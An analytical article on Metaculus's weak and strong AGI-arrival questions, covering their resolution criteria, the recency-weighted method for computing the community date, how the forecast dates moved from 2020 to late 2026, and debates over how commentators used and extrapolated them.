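# Metaculus forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive, 2020 to 2026

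## What the two Metaculus questions ask and how the community date is calculated

Metaculus is a public website where people forecast future events and are scored on their accuracy. Since 2020 it has carried two questions about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do. There is no agreed test for AGI, so each question defines it by four tasks that a single AI system must be able to do. Each question has a community date for AGI's arrival, which changes as users revise their forecasts. *Less Noise, More Truth*, Metaculus' account of its own method, describes the company's question on the arrival of AGI as one of its most cited.

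Anyone can sign up for Metaculus and forecast. Unlike traders on a prediction market, users do not buy shares or stake money. Metaculus has leaderboards, medals and some tournaments with cash prizes, but most forecasters are unpaid. Metaculus says they take part largely because they enjoy it and like to be right.

### The tests

Metaculus question 3479, here called "the weak question", asks when the first "weakly general AI system" will be devised, tested and publicly announced. It opened on 18 January 2020. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) lists its author only as Anthony, presumably Aguirre. The introduction cited expert surveys whose answers ran from 2040 to well past 2100, in the hope that Metaculus users could narrow that range. Question 5121, here called "the strong question", drops the word "weakly" and sets harder tasks. According to Metaculus' *When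 will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), it opened on 23 August 2020 and closes on 24 December 2199. The weak question closes on 1 January 2200.

The web address of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* still contains an older title, which referred to the first "artificial general intelligence system". That helps explain why people have quoted the weak question's date as a date for AGI without qualification.

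The resolution criteria are the conditions that an AI system must meet before Metaculus closes a question with an answer. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces them in full for the weak question. Two other sources copy the criteria for the strong question. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* mirrors the question on a play-money prediction market, and Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* preserves part of the text as it stood on 15 March 2026.

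| | Weak question | Strong question |
|---|---|---|
| Human yardstick | A typical college-educated person could do all four tasks easily | At least some people could do each task |
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio files |
| Language or knowledge | Score 90% or more on a robust set of Winograd schemas | Average at least 90% across the subjects of MMLU |
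| Problem-solving | Reach the 75th percentile of students in SAT mathematics, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS with a single answer to each |
| Action | Learn *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, within the equivalent of 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, from written instructions |

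In a Turing test, judges converse with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. In an adversarial version, the judges ask hard questions meant to expose the machine. The Loebner Prize was a Turing test competition for chatbots. A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that takes common sense to resolve. For example, in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", the reader must work out that "it" is the trophy. The SAT is an American college entrance exam, and *Montezuma's Revenge* is an old Atari exploration game. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues created both MMLU, a question-and-answer test covering dozens of academic and professional subjects, and APPS, a collection of programming problems.

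Both questions also require a single "unified" system to complete every task. It should be able, for instance, to explain its reasoning on an exam problem, or to name the objects in front of it while it plays the game or builds the car. This requirement is meant to exclude a bundle of specialised programs presented as one system.

The weak question can be resolved by a public demonstration or by a confident and credible statement from the developers that their system could meet the criteria. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. The strong question, in the wording preserved on Manifold, can be resolved in the same three ways, whichever comes first. According to Metaculus's FAQ, only administrators can formally resolve questions, and for the strong question they also judge whether a Turing test was well designed. The answer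 is the date when somebody first described the system and its abilities in public, which may be well before the ruling.

### A change to the strong question

The strong question's criteria changed while people were forecasting on it. Manifold's copy requires at least 75% accuracy on every MMLU task as well as the 90% average. Longterm Wiki's March 2026 copy keeps the average but not the per-task minimum. The copies do not show who removed the minimum, or when. The later copy links to a January 2025 archive of the model-car instructions, so someone revised at least that part after the start of 2025.

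Removing the floor made the criterion easier to meet. Previously, a poor score or faulty answer keys in one subject could keep an otherwise excellent system from qualifying, but now high scores in other subjects can make up for it. Metaculus acknowledges in its FAQ that edits that change an open question's meaning can harm some forecasters' scores, and treats this mainly as a matter of fairness. The harm here is probably slight, since the Turing test and the model car were always likely to be the last criteria met, but forecasts made in 2021 and 2026 are not of exactly the same event.

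### What AI had passed by late 2026

Neither question had resolved as of June 2026, when Metaculus listed both as open. *When will the first general AI system be devised* was still taking forecasts after 10 November.

Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) summarises the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick's tally of progress on the weak question. By his count, GPT-4.5 had passed a Loebner-style Turing test, GPT-3 had handled the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 had reached the required SAT score, which left only the Atari game. However, the question requires a single model to meet all four criteria. A newer model could probably match the earlier ones on those three, but someone still has to demonstrate it or credibly vouch for it.

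Two of Mollick's three criteria are also less secure than they look. The 2023 LessWrong post *On the Loebner Silver Prize* argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only one with an opponent. Metaculus administrators have similarly read the criterion as a test with reasonably well-informed judges who are trying to expose the machine. The Loebner competition ended after 2019, so there is no official contest left to win. A companion question, Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), resolved as "Ambiguous" in March 2025. The weak question avoids this problem because it asks only for a test "of the type". A commercial chatbot, however clever, also more or less reveals that it is a chatbot when it politely refuses to explain how to make a chemical weapon.

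The hard part of the SAT criterion is its limit on how many SAT papers can be in the model's training data. AI companies rarely disclose what they train on, and a model trained on much of the public internet has very likely seen more than ten SAT papers. The mathematics stopped being an obstacle long ago. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark far harder than any school exam.

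No developer appears to have shown a general-purpose model learning *Montezuma's Revenge* within the 100-hour limit, possibly because none has tried. AGI Society reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments in which the system has to work out the goal for itself. ARC-AGI-3 is a different test, so this result doesn't prove that Astra could learn the Atari game, but it suggests that the lack of a demonstration is only weak evidence of a lack of ability.

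AI has clearly met only one of the strong question's criteria, the MMLU average. Google reported 90.0% for its Gemini Ultra model in December 2023. Current models should also be able to solve interview-level programming problems easily, but OpenAI's headline results for Astra include no APPS score, and a public result at the required level is hard to find. The other two criteria have not been publicly demonstrated. A related question with a similar conversation test, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), was still open in October 2025. Nobody seems to have shown a general AI system building the Ferrari.

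On 6 September 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived", referring to GPT-6 Astra. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* recounts that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had been a little more careful. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes remarks in which he suggested that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model. Elsewhere he added: "For me personally, I do think we're there."

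As AGI Society points out, neither man named a definition or a test. Their statements therefore don't resolve the Metaculus questions, even though both questions accept a developer's word. The developer has to vouch that its system meets the specific requirements, such as the Turing test and the model car, and Brockman vouched only for "AGI". The unified clause also matters, because a company's systems may together do things that no single one of them can do. In the same days, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about fluid flow. By OpenAI's account, a stronger internal model generated the proposed proof, and the company then used Astra to formalise and verify it. The proof was still subject to independent scrutiny when AGI Society wrote on 10 September.

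### Whether the tests stand for AGI

The usual complaint about both questions is that a system could pass every test and still be unable to do most people's jobs. Nearly all the tasks are short, from exam problems that take minutes to a two-hour test conversation. An office job involves projects that run for weeks, with changing instructions and mistakes that somebody has to notice and fix, and high benchmark scores are little evidence that a system could handle them. On Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders put the chance at 76% that the market's author won't consider the system that resolves the strong question to be AGI. The market is tiny and its author alone decides the outcome, so the figure shows little more than that the worry exists.

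Defenders of the questions accept that the criteria are not what most people mean by AGI, but argue that a forecasting question needs conditions that strangers can check, and "able to do most intellectual work" is not such a condition. The dispute of September 2026 supports their argument. Without a fixed test, Huang could declare that AGI had arrived and Marcus could deny it, while Forrester accuses Marcus of shifting the standard towards superintelligence. Defenders add that a single system able to converse undetected for two hours, write programs, answer expert questions and build a model from instructions would have enormous consequences, whether or not it was called AGI. Such a system would very probably also be able to do many things that nobody had tested.

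The reply defends having criteria better than it defends these particular criteria, because the mismatch runs in both directions. Software that could do all desk work but could not steer a robot arm would transform the economy and leave the strong question open. There was a real example by late 2026, when models were solving research mathematics although even the weak question, which includes a school exam and an Atari game, had still been open in June. It is also unclear how many forecasters answer the question as written. Some have surely read the criteria closely, but others may be entering their own idea of when "AGI" will come, and the published date does not separate the two groups.

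### From individual forecasts to one date

Forecasters on both questions enter a probability curve over future dates, built from up to five bell-shaped components (logistic distributions), each with its own weight. Someone who expects AGI either soon, by present methods, or much later, after an unknown breakthrough, can put one peak at 2029 and another at 2060. Forecasters can also assign some probability to dates beyond the end of the range. In early 2025 the community gave a 1.7% probability to the strong question's criteria being met after 2199 or never.

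Metaculus then merges the curves. It takes each user's latest forecast, numbers the forecasts from the oldest (1) to the newest (n), and gives forecast number i a weight proportional to e^√i. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability that forecaster i assigns to the event having happened by date t, the community's probability is the weighted average

F(t) = Σ e^√i · Fᵢ(t) / Σ e^√i

The median date is the date when F(t) reaches 50%. The quartiles, which show how uncertain the community is, are the dates when it reaches 25% and 75%. Metaculus describes this "community prediction" as a median of user forecasts weighted by recency. More precisely, on a date question it is the median of the merged curve, which may differ from the median of individual users' median dates.

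The weights heavily favour new forecasts. A common rule of thumb is that about √n new forecasts are enough to move the result substantially. This is because going k places back from the newest forecast multiplies the weight by roughly e^(−k/(2√n)), so the weight fades over a number of places proportional to √n. In the spring of 2022, one of the AGI questions had 298 forecasters. The newest 17 forecasts (about √298), under 6% of the total, carried about 41% of the weight, and the newest forecast had around eleven million times the weight of the oldest.

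Suppose all 298 people give a 50% chance of AGI by 2040, and 17 of them then raise their figure to 80%. A plain average would rise to just under 52%. In the weighted average, those 17 newest forecasts carry 41% of the weight, so it rises to 0.59 × 50% + 0.41 × 80%, or about 62%. The median date moves to before 2040, although the other 281 people have not changed their forecasts. With 1,900 forecasters, as on the strong question in late 2026, the newest 44 forecasts carry the same share of the weight.

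Recent forecasts get more weight because many users forecast once and never return, and their old opinions would otherwise hold the date in place for years. Users can also withdraw a forecast, or reaffirm it, which makes it count as new. The date therefore depends a good deal on who has visited lately, and a sudden move can mean either that regular forecasters have changed their minds or that a few dozen new people with different views have arrived. The weights ignore past accuracy, so a newcomer who forecasts this morning outweighs a veteran with an excellent record who last forecast in the spring. Metaculus used to calculate a second figure, the Metaculus Prediction, that did weight users by skill, but retired it in November 2024. The community date excludes bots by default.

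## How the community dates moved from 2020 to 2026

Both community dates are now decades earlier than they were at their peaks, but neither fell steadily. The weak question's date fell from about 2050 to 2032 during 2020, rose to 2047 in 2021, and fell to January 2026 by the spring of 2023. It then moved gradually later, to June 2028, before falling again in the second half of 2026. The strong question's date fell from 2057 to 2031 in about a year and has mostly stayed between 2030 and 2033 since late 2024.

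The readings from December 2024 onwards come from Metaculus' own pages. The older ones come mainly from people who wrote the date down at the time. Scott Alexander did so on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) and *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022). Leong's *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022) pointed out the big fall of April 2022, and commenters there added earlier readings. The New Savanna blog post *The end of the world is getting nearer* (2022) lists a series of readings of the weak question from that year. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* recorded both dates a month before ChatGPT came out. The Decoder's news article *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* compared both dates in spring 2023 with those of a year earlier.

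The table gives median dates, with the quartiles in brackets where they are known.

| Date of reading | Weak question | Strong question | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | not yet open | The Decoder |
| August 2020 | 2032 | – | Comment under Leong |
| 8 February 2021 | 2036 (2029 to 2059) | – | Astral Codex Ten |
| October 2021 | 2047 | – | Comment under Leong |
| About March 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 | The Decoder |
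| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | – | Leong |
| 18 April 2022 | 2033 | – | Astral Codex Ten |
| 21 April 2022 | January 2032 | – | New Savanna |
| 19 June 2022 | January 2029 | – | New Savanna |
| July 2022 | March 2029 | June 2036 | New Savanna (weak); a Metaculus user's comment (strong) |
| September 2022 | – | July 2043 | The same user's comment |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | Hadshar |
| 9 December 2022 | October 2027 | – | New Savanna |
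| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| 22 December 2024 | – | January 2032 (July 2027 to April 2043) | Metaculus |
| 28 January 2025 | December 2026 (September 2025 to October 2029) | – | Metaculus |
| 22 February 2025 | – | April 2030 (October 2026 to April 2038) | Metaculus |
| About June 2025 | February 2027 | July 2033 | Metaculus |
| 18 July 2025 | May 2027 (December 2025 to May 2030) | – | Metaculus |
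| 31 August 2025 | April 2027 (January 2026 to June 2030) | – | Metaculus |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 to June 2045) | Metaculus |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 (November 2026 to March 2032) | February 2033 (March 2029 to June 2041) | Metaculus |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) | November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) | Metaculus |
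| Early December 2026 | – | April 2030 | Metaculus |

The April 2022 readings are for the weak question, although Leong's post referred only to "the first AGI". Ryan Carey warned under the post that the criteria amounted to four tasks that were "already almost solved", and Alexander named the weak question six days later. Only weeks before, the date for the strong question had been around 2057.

### GPT-3 and the rise of 2021

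In May 2020, OpenAI published GPT-3, the language model that first showed many people what scale alone could do. The strong question opened three months later, so it has no forecasts from before GPT-3 to compare with later ones. The weak question was already open, and its date fell by about 18 years between early 2020 and August. The drop is consistent with GPT-3 changing people's minds, but the evidence is thin. There are only two readings, months apart, and according to The Decoder, the question began with about 20 forecasters. In a group that small, a few new arrivals can shift the median by years whatever the news.

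The date then rose from 2032 in November 2020 to 2036 by February 2021 and 2047 by October. Some upward drift is normal on a question like this, because each month that passes without AGI rules out the earliest dates. If people think AGI has the same chance of arriving in every future year, the median moves one year later each year. The rise of 15 years in 11 months was much faster than that.

Nobody has a good explanation for this. Greg Colbourn, commenting under Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023), wondered whether forecasters were reacting to the absence of a GPT-4. A plot under the same post shows that the strong date also drifted later in 2021. The writer Gwern replied that this was odd, because he recalled 2021 being full of research supporting the view that larger models keep getting better. If he is right, the dates moved later for most of a year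 while the evidence favored earlier ones.

### The fall of 2022 and early 2023

Three notable pieces of AI work appeared within about a week in late March and early April 2022. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper suggested that developers could train better models with the same computing power. Google announced PaLM, a large language model, and OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which made pictures from written descriptions. By 18 April the weak date had moved from about 2042 to 2033.

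On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander called the move to 2033 the sharpest correction in the question's history, but noted that the date had also been 2033 in 2020. He doubted that the releases could justify the move. He pointed out that forecasters had cut the expected time to AGI by about half, even though he could think of four or five equally exciting developments in the previous decade.

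Alexander said another possible cause was an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky had published it at the start of April on LessWrong, a forum that many of Metaculus' AI forecasters read. He wrote that he had become extremely pessimistic about humanity's chances. Alexander said the essay contained little new about timelines but its tone frightened people, and he worried that members of an insular group were persuading one another. The essay and the three releases came too close together to separate their effects by timing alone.

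New Savanna recorded how the date moved the day after Alexander's post. It was November 2032 at about 2 pm on 19 April, 14 June 2032 at 4:42 pm, and 6 February 2032 early the next morning. News about AI is unlikely to explain a move of about five months in under three hours. A stream of visitors from a popular blog could easily have caused it, since Metaculus gives recent forecasts much more weight.

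The case for a causal link is stronger for Gato, which DeepMind announced on 12 May. Gato was a single neural network that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and control a robot arm. By 19 June the weak date was January 2029, three years earlier than in late April. One forecaster on the question, who had predicted 2034 when the community date was 2042, explained that their main doubt had been whether anyone would try to combine language and game-playing in one system. If researchers never became excited about doing so, the question could have stayed open long after AI was capable of all the tasks. Gato removed most of that doubt, and the forecaster moved their date to 2026.

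This is a good reason to change a forecast on the weak question, but it mainly concerns what researchers would choose to build. Somebody could make the same revision without expecting AI to take over most intellectual work any sooner. The forecaster also said they tended to defer somewhat to the community. If many people do that, a fall in the published date will cause further falls.

ChatGPT seems to have moved the weak date less than its fame would suggest. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, but Hadshar had already recorded a weak date of 2028 on 31 October. More than four-fifths of the fall from October 2042 to January 2026 had happened before anyone outside OpenAI could use ChatGPT. On 9 December the date was 30 October 2027, and New Savanna concluded that if ChatGPT had moved the date at all, it was "not by much". Nine days may be too short a time to judge, though, since many people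 took weeks to try the chatbot.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Ten days later, Leong reported that the weak date was a little over two years away and the strong date about ten. The Decoder, also writing after the release, gave January 2026 for the weak date and October 2031 for the strong one. It said both dates had moved by about 25 years within a year. That is right for the strong date, but by The Decoder's own figures the weak date had moved by less than 17 years since the previous spring. The weak date's change since early 2020 was closer to 25 years.

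The strong date moved from 2040 at the end of October 2022 to October 2031 in spring 2023, about a third of its total drop from mid-2057. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were both released in that interval, and without readings in between, the nine-year drop can't be divided between them.

There are also two reasons to be careful about matching moves in the strong question's date to releases. First, Gwern thought that the plot turned downwards around December 2021, before PaLM, Gato or any of the other obvious candidates. Another commenter replied that the data were too noisy to identify the month, and mentioned early work on chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Second, the date moved seven years later, from June 2036 at one point in July 2022 to July 2043 in September, although AI suffered no obvious setback that summer. A fall of similar size just after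 a release could therefore also be partly chance.

### Newcomers or changed minds

In a comment on Leong's 2022 post, the economist Basil Halperin asked whether the community date had moved earlier in April because new forecasters had joined or because existing ones had changed their minds. He noted that the number of forecasters had risen 25% in a month, from 284 to 354. Another commenter counted about 60 new forecasters in the previous few days, but did not know whether they had read the new papers and thought carefully or were following a frightened crowd.

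Newcomers could make the median date earlier even if Metaculus counted everyone equally. Suppose all 70 newcomers were certain AGI would come early, and none of the 284 existing forecasters changed their forecasts. The median is the date by which the 354 forecasters' probabilities that AGI has arrived add up to 177, half the total. The newcomers would contribute 70, leaving 107 for the existing forecasters, an average of 38% each. The median would therefore move to the date by which the old forecast gave a 38% chance of AGI.

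In early April, partway through the decline, the median was 2039 and the forecast gave a 30% chance of AGI by about 2030. Newcomers who were certain of early dates would have moved the median to the old 38% point, somewhere near 2033 or 2034. If they gave those dates an 80% chance, the median would have fallen only to the old 43% point, or roughly 2036. So if every forecast counted equally, an influx of newcomers could have produced much of the April decline, but only if they agreed with one another to an unusual degree.

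Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts. If the 70 newcomers had also made the 70 most recent forecasts, they would have carried about seven-eighths of the total weight, and the community date would have been close to their own median. But 70 existing users who revised their forecasts just as recently would have had the same influence. Newcomers could therefore have caused the fall, but the headcount isn't enough to establish that they did.

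There is some evidence that established users moved too. The forecaster who reacted to Gato already had a forecast on the question. Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020) asked what AGI date the site's best forecasters would give on that day, presumably for the weak question, since the strong one did not yet exist when it opened. The answer was June 2030, only about 15 months later than the ordinary community's date that week. When forecasting closed on 26 April, the 81 participants expected an answer of around May 2035 and gave only a 25% chance to anything before May 2031. Forecasters with strong records on the site are unlikely to have been mostly April's newcomers, although there is no earlier reading of their date to show how far they had moved.

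The weak date also stayed down, falling further to 2029 in June and 2027 in December. If April's drop had been a brief panic among visitors, returning regulars should have pulled the median back up within weeks, because their new forecasts would have outweighed the visitors' old ones. The strong date's rebound between July and September looks more like the effect of a temporary influx.

To measure how much newcomers contributed to the median's fall, someone would need each user's forecasts and their dates. They could then recalculate the median using only people who had forecast before April 2022. The difference between the fall in that median and the fall in the published one would be the newcomers' contribution. Repeating the calculation with equal weights for all forecasters would help show how much of the fall came from a minority who happened to forecast last.

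### From 2025 to late 2026

The weak date moved later throughout this period until the summer of 2026, apart from a small dip in August 2025. In January 2025 the forecast was December 2026, and by June 2026 it was June 2028, a delay of 18 months over 17 months. At every reading in between, the weak system was about 20 to 24 months away. One would expect this if forecasters saw steady progress in AI but nobody demonstrating the four tasks.

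Between December 2024 and February 2025, the strong date fell from January 2032 to April 2030, while the number of forecasters rose from 1,437 to 1,499. If those 62 newcomers had all forecast last, they would have carried more than half the weight, so a small group of newcomers could still dominate the date even as the question grew. By about June 2025 the date had jumped by more than three years, to July 2033, and it then barely moved for a year. The cause of the jump is unclear.

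These swings are small compared with the community's uncertainty. In October 2025 the middle half of the forecast for the strong system ran from October 2028 to June 2045, a range of almost 17 years. The drop in 2022 was large relative to the uncertainty at the time. In February 2021 forecasters had given the weak system only a 25% chance of arriving before 2029, but two years later their median was January 2026.

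Both dates moved earlier again between 20 June and 26 October 2026, the weak date by nearly ten months to 3 September 2027 and the strong date by more than two years to 8 November 2030. The ranges also narrowed, with the middle half of the strong forecast shrinking from about 12 years to eight and a half. By 26 October, the weak question's lower quartile, 23 September 2026, was already in the past, so the community was in effect giving a one-in-four chance that somebody had already announced a qualifying system, although some of that probability may come from forecasts that nobody had updated.

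OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the public argument over whether it was AGI, came between those two readings. This is the natural explanation for the change, but the readings are four months apart, so the evidence is weaker than it was for Gato, where a forecaster gave a reason.

By early December the strong date had moved forward another seven months, to 15 April 2030. Metaculus' page listed several factors bearing on the question, including *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a forecast published on 10 November by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI scenarios. The update cited an estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. At least some Metaculus users had therefore seen the update, but there is no evidence of how many changed their forecasts because of it. The new strong date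 is only 11 days later than February 2025's, but the expected wait has shortened from about five years to less than three and a half.

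## How LessWrong and the press used the shifts, and whether the shifts were predictable

People who cited the Metaculus dates were usually interested in how far the dates had moved. In April 2022, when the weak AGI date had dropped to 2036, Chris Leong called the change massive and took it as a reason to speed up alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. He conceded in a footnote that some readers would not call the criteria AGI. His March 2023 post, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, was a few lines long and linked to both questions without giving the criteria or the quartiles. He did note that the dates are for when the systems become publicly known, and that the systems might exist earlier.

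Leong ended by asking whether this was the "fire alarm" for AGI, alluding to Yudkowsky's argument that no signal would tell everybody at once that it was time to act. Ben Pace replied that it obviously wasn't, since most governments didn't know that Metaculus existed.

On the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, a sceptic answered the same post by predicting no AGI within ten years and an AI bubble like the dot-com boom. Metaculus's median of about ten years gives nearly even odds that the sceptic is right about AGI, which readers can easily miss if they see only the median.

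The Decoder described the tests in more detail. Its spring 2023 article listed the SAT exam, the Atari game, the two-hour Turing test and the assembly task, and explained that one system had to do all of them. But it gave no quartiles, and its headline said Metaculus predicted "human-like AI by 2026", although the community had put half its probability after January 2026.

Major news outlets seem to have made less use of the dates. Henshall (2024), in *When Might AI Outsmart Us*, reviewed AGI forecasts for TIME magazine without mentioning Metaculus. He used a survey of AI researchers, a panel of elite forecasters and a model based on computing power. For each, he described what was being forecast and gave the probability at more than one date, which is better practice than that of most people who cited Metaculus.

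### 80,000 Hours and its critic

The careers charity 80,000 Hours has used the strong question's date for longer than most. As of February 2026, its *Shrinking AGI timelines* gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033. It left out the upper quartile, which shows how late AGI might be, and sent readers to Metaculus for the four conditions. An earlier version had given 2027 and 2031, as of December 2024. Both dates had therefore moved two years later in 14 months, but the charity based its case for shrinking timelines on the longer run, in which the median had fallen from 50 years away in 2020. The weak question's date was about 30 years away early that year, so the 50-year figure can't come from it and presumably describes the strong question soon after it opened.

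In 2025, 80,000 Hours also cited the strong question in an EA Forum post about its strategy, and a reader objected strongly. The reader argued that forecasters on the question were not necessarily forecasting AGI in any sense that matters for catastrophic risk, because a system could pass the tests without being able to replace an office worker. The reader granted that any system that passed might be only a year or two of normal research away from doing so, but said this was a substantial assumption that needed defending.

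The charity's representative agreed that the question was "a mediocre proxy for AGI". They had included it mainly to show how much their own timelines and other people's had changed. Internally, they used DeepMind researchers' definition of AGI as a system at least as good as half of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. A footnote in the original strategy document had explained the mismatch, but they had cut it from the forum post for brevity. They still thought the question was the closest proxy on any public prediction site. When they asked the reader for something better, the reader had nothing to suggest.

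This defence is reasonable if the date is only there to show that opinion has moved, since imperfect criteria then matter less, provided they stay roughly the same. But a reader who sees "50% by 2033" will naturally take it as a forecast of AGI, and the footnote that would have corrected them was cut.

### A line through the forecasts

Gabe M, a commenter on Leong's 2023 post, fitted a straight line to the history of the strong date and found that it was moving about 5.5 years earlier with each year that passed. He then extended the line to work out when the predicted date of AGI would be the current date.

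Suppose the line stands at M₀ at time t₀ and falls by r years per year. The remaining wait is M₀ − t₀. It shrinks by r + 1 years per year, because the predicted date comes r years closer while the calendar advances by one. They meet at

t = t₀ + (M₀ − t₀) / (r + 1)

With r = 5.5 the divisor is 6.5, and Gabe M's answer was 9 October 2025. That date was 2.54 years away when he drew his line in March 2023, and 2.54 × 6.5 is 16.5 years, so the line must have stood near 2040 at the time. The actual median was then about October 2031, eight years earlier.

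Gwern attributed this to the plot's upside-down V shape. A single straight line through both halves averages the rise of 2021 with the fall that followed, so it is too shallow and, at the right-hand edge, too high. Gabe M then fitted a line to only the forecasts from 2022 onwards. The forecast date on this line fell by 16 years per year, and extending it put the arrival of AGI on 31 October 2023. The line's value in March was about 2033, much closer to the actual median, but the extension assumed that the fastest fall in the question's history would continue.

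| Assumption | Fall per year | Line in March 2023 | Meets the calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line through all the data | 5.5 years | about 2040 | 9 October 2025 |
| Straight line through the data since 2022 | 16 years | about 2033 | 31 October 2023 |
| Slope from all the data, starting at the actual median | 5.5 years | October 2031 | July 2024 |
| One sharp drop in early 2022, then flat | 0 | October 2031 | October 2031 |

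The last row follows a suggestion by another commenter, dsj, who warned that the choice of model "can sometimes preordain the conclusion". dsj read the data as showing one steep revision by the community in early 2022 and little change since, apart from noise. On that reading, the same data give an answer eight years later than Halloween 2023. By contrast, when Gabe M reloaded his data and the slope changed from 6.5 to 5.5, his answer moved by only four months.

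The strong question was still open when both of his dates had passed. In October 2025, when his first line was due to reach the present, the community's forecast was June 2033. The strong forecast moved only about 11 months earlier between spring 2023 and 26 October 2026, and another seven months earlier by early December, so the flat line has been the most accurate so far.

The method is also odd, because forecasters who believed that their median would reach the present in October 2025 would have entered that date straight away. Trusting the line means assuming that they will keep making the same mistake, and that an outsider who extends the line can see it when they can't. Yudkowsky had made more or less that accusation a year earlier.

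### Yudkowsky and the unscored forecast

On 18 April 2022, shortly after the weak date fell to 2033, Yudkowsky complained online about having to watch others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" that he had "jumped ahead of 6 years earlier". He wondered whether forecasters would give a saner date if Metaculus asked them to predict what its forecast would be in three years. On 12 May, the date fell again after DeepMind announced Gato, and he wrote, "I didn't update off this."

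Jotto999 (2022), in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, replied on LessWrong that nobody could check any of this. A track record needs enough forecasts to rule out luck, each registered in advance with probabilities and worded clearly enough for people to agree on the outcome. Yudkowsky had said only that his behaviour seemed to imply a median "well before 2050". Jotto999 compared him to a financial pundit who always predicts trouble and takes credit whenever the market falls. Yudkowsky could have set the sliders on the question page to match his own distribution and posted a screenshot.

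Yudkowsky had said he avoided naming years because he feared that his stated probabilities would be worse than his intuitions, and that talk of timelines was bad for people's mental health. Jotto999 answered that people get better at stating probabilities with practice, and doubted that withholding timelines protected the mental health of people who were already being told they were doomed.

Yudkowsky's defenders thought the complaint about Metaculus was right whatever his record. Zack M. Davis suggested that the "6 years" were counted from AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion Go player in 2016. On this account, Yudkowsky concluded then that deep learning works, while the Metaculus crowd needed to see PaLM, DALL-E 2 and Gato. Daniel Kokotajlo agreed that Yudkowsky had hardly any record, but said the forecasters should have moved sooner because Gato only combined components published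 over the previous few years.

That is a fair criticism of anyone who was surprised that Gato could work, but it does not apply to forecasters who had doubted that any laboratory would bother to build such a system. The announcement gave them new information. A commenter under Leong's 2023 post made a similar point about GPT-4, arguing that before the public could try these models, claims about AGI came with the same breathless hype as crypto scams, and outsiders had no good way to tell them apart.

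Yudkowsky replied to Jotto999 that his April remark had implied the Metaculus date would move again within three years. It moved within a month, and he claimed this as a successful prediction, "if something of a meta one". Eli Tyre answered that if the date had not moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question, and everyone would have forgotten the remark.

Another commenter, artifex, argued that the prediction was too easy to deserve credit. The median on the strong question was so volatile that artifex gave an 80% chance that it would move five years earlier at some point in the next three years, and an 85% chance that it would move five years later. Both soon happened. The median moved seven years later between July and September 2022, and by the time artifex returned to the thread, it had moved back more than five years, to March 2038. artifex admitted that Metaculus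 was full of inconsistencies and that some of its movements were predictable even on average. But most Metaculus forecasters are unpaid and have thousands of questions to choose from, so finding a mistake on one question doesn't make someone a better forecaster than them.

The volatility argument holds for the strong question, but Yudkowsky's April remark was about the weak one, and no available reading shows that forecast lengthening by five years after April 2022. Three years after his remark, the forecast date was around the beginning of 2027, six years earlier than the forecast when he made it. The forecasts therefore moved in the direction he implied and stayed there. Metaculus had something like the forecast of a forecast that he wanted, a question about what date its top forecasters would give in July 2022, but the participants were off by about five years.

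None of this shows that he was right about AI, because the community's later opinion could also be wrong. In spring 2023 the community's median for the weak question reached January 2026, which may have been too early, since the question was still open in late October 2026.

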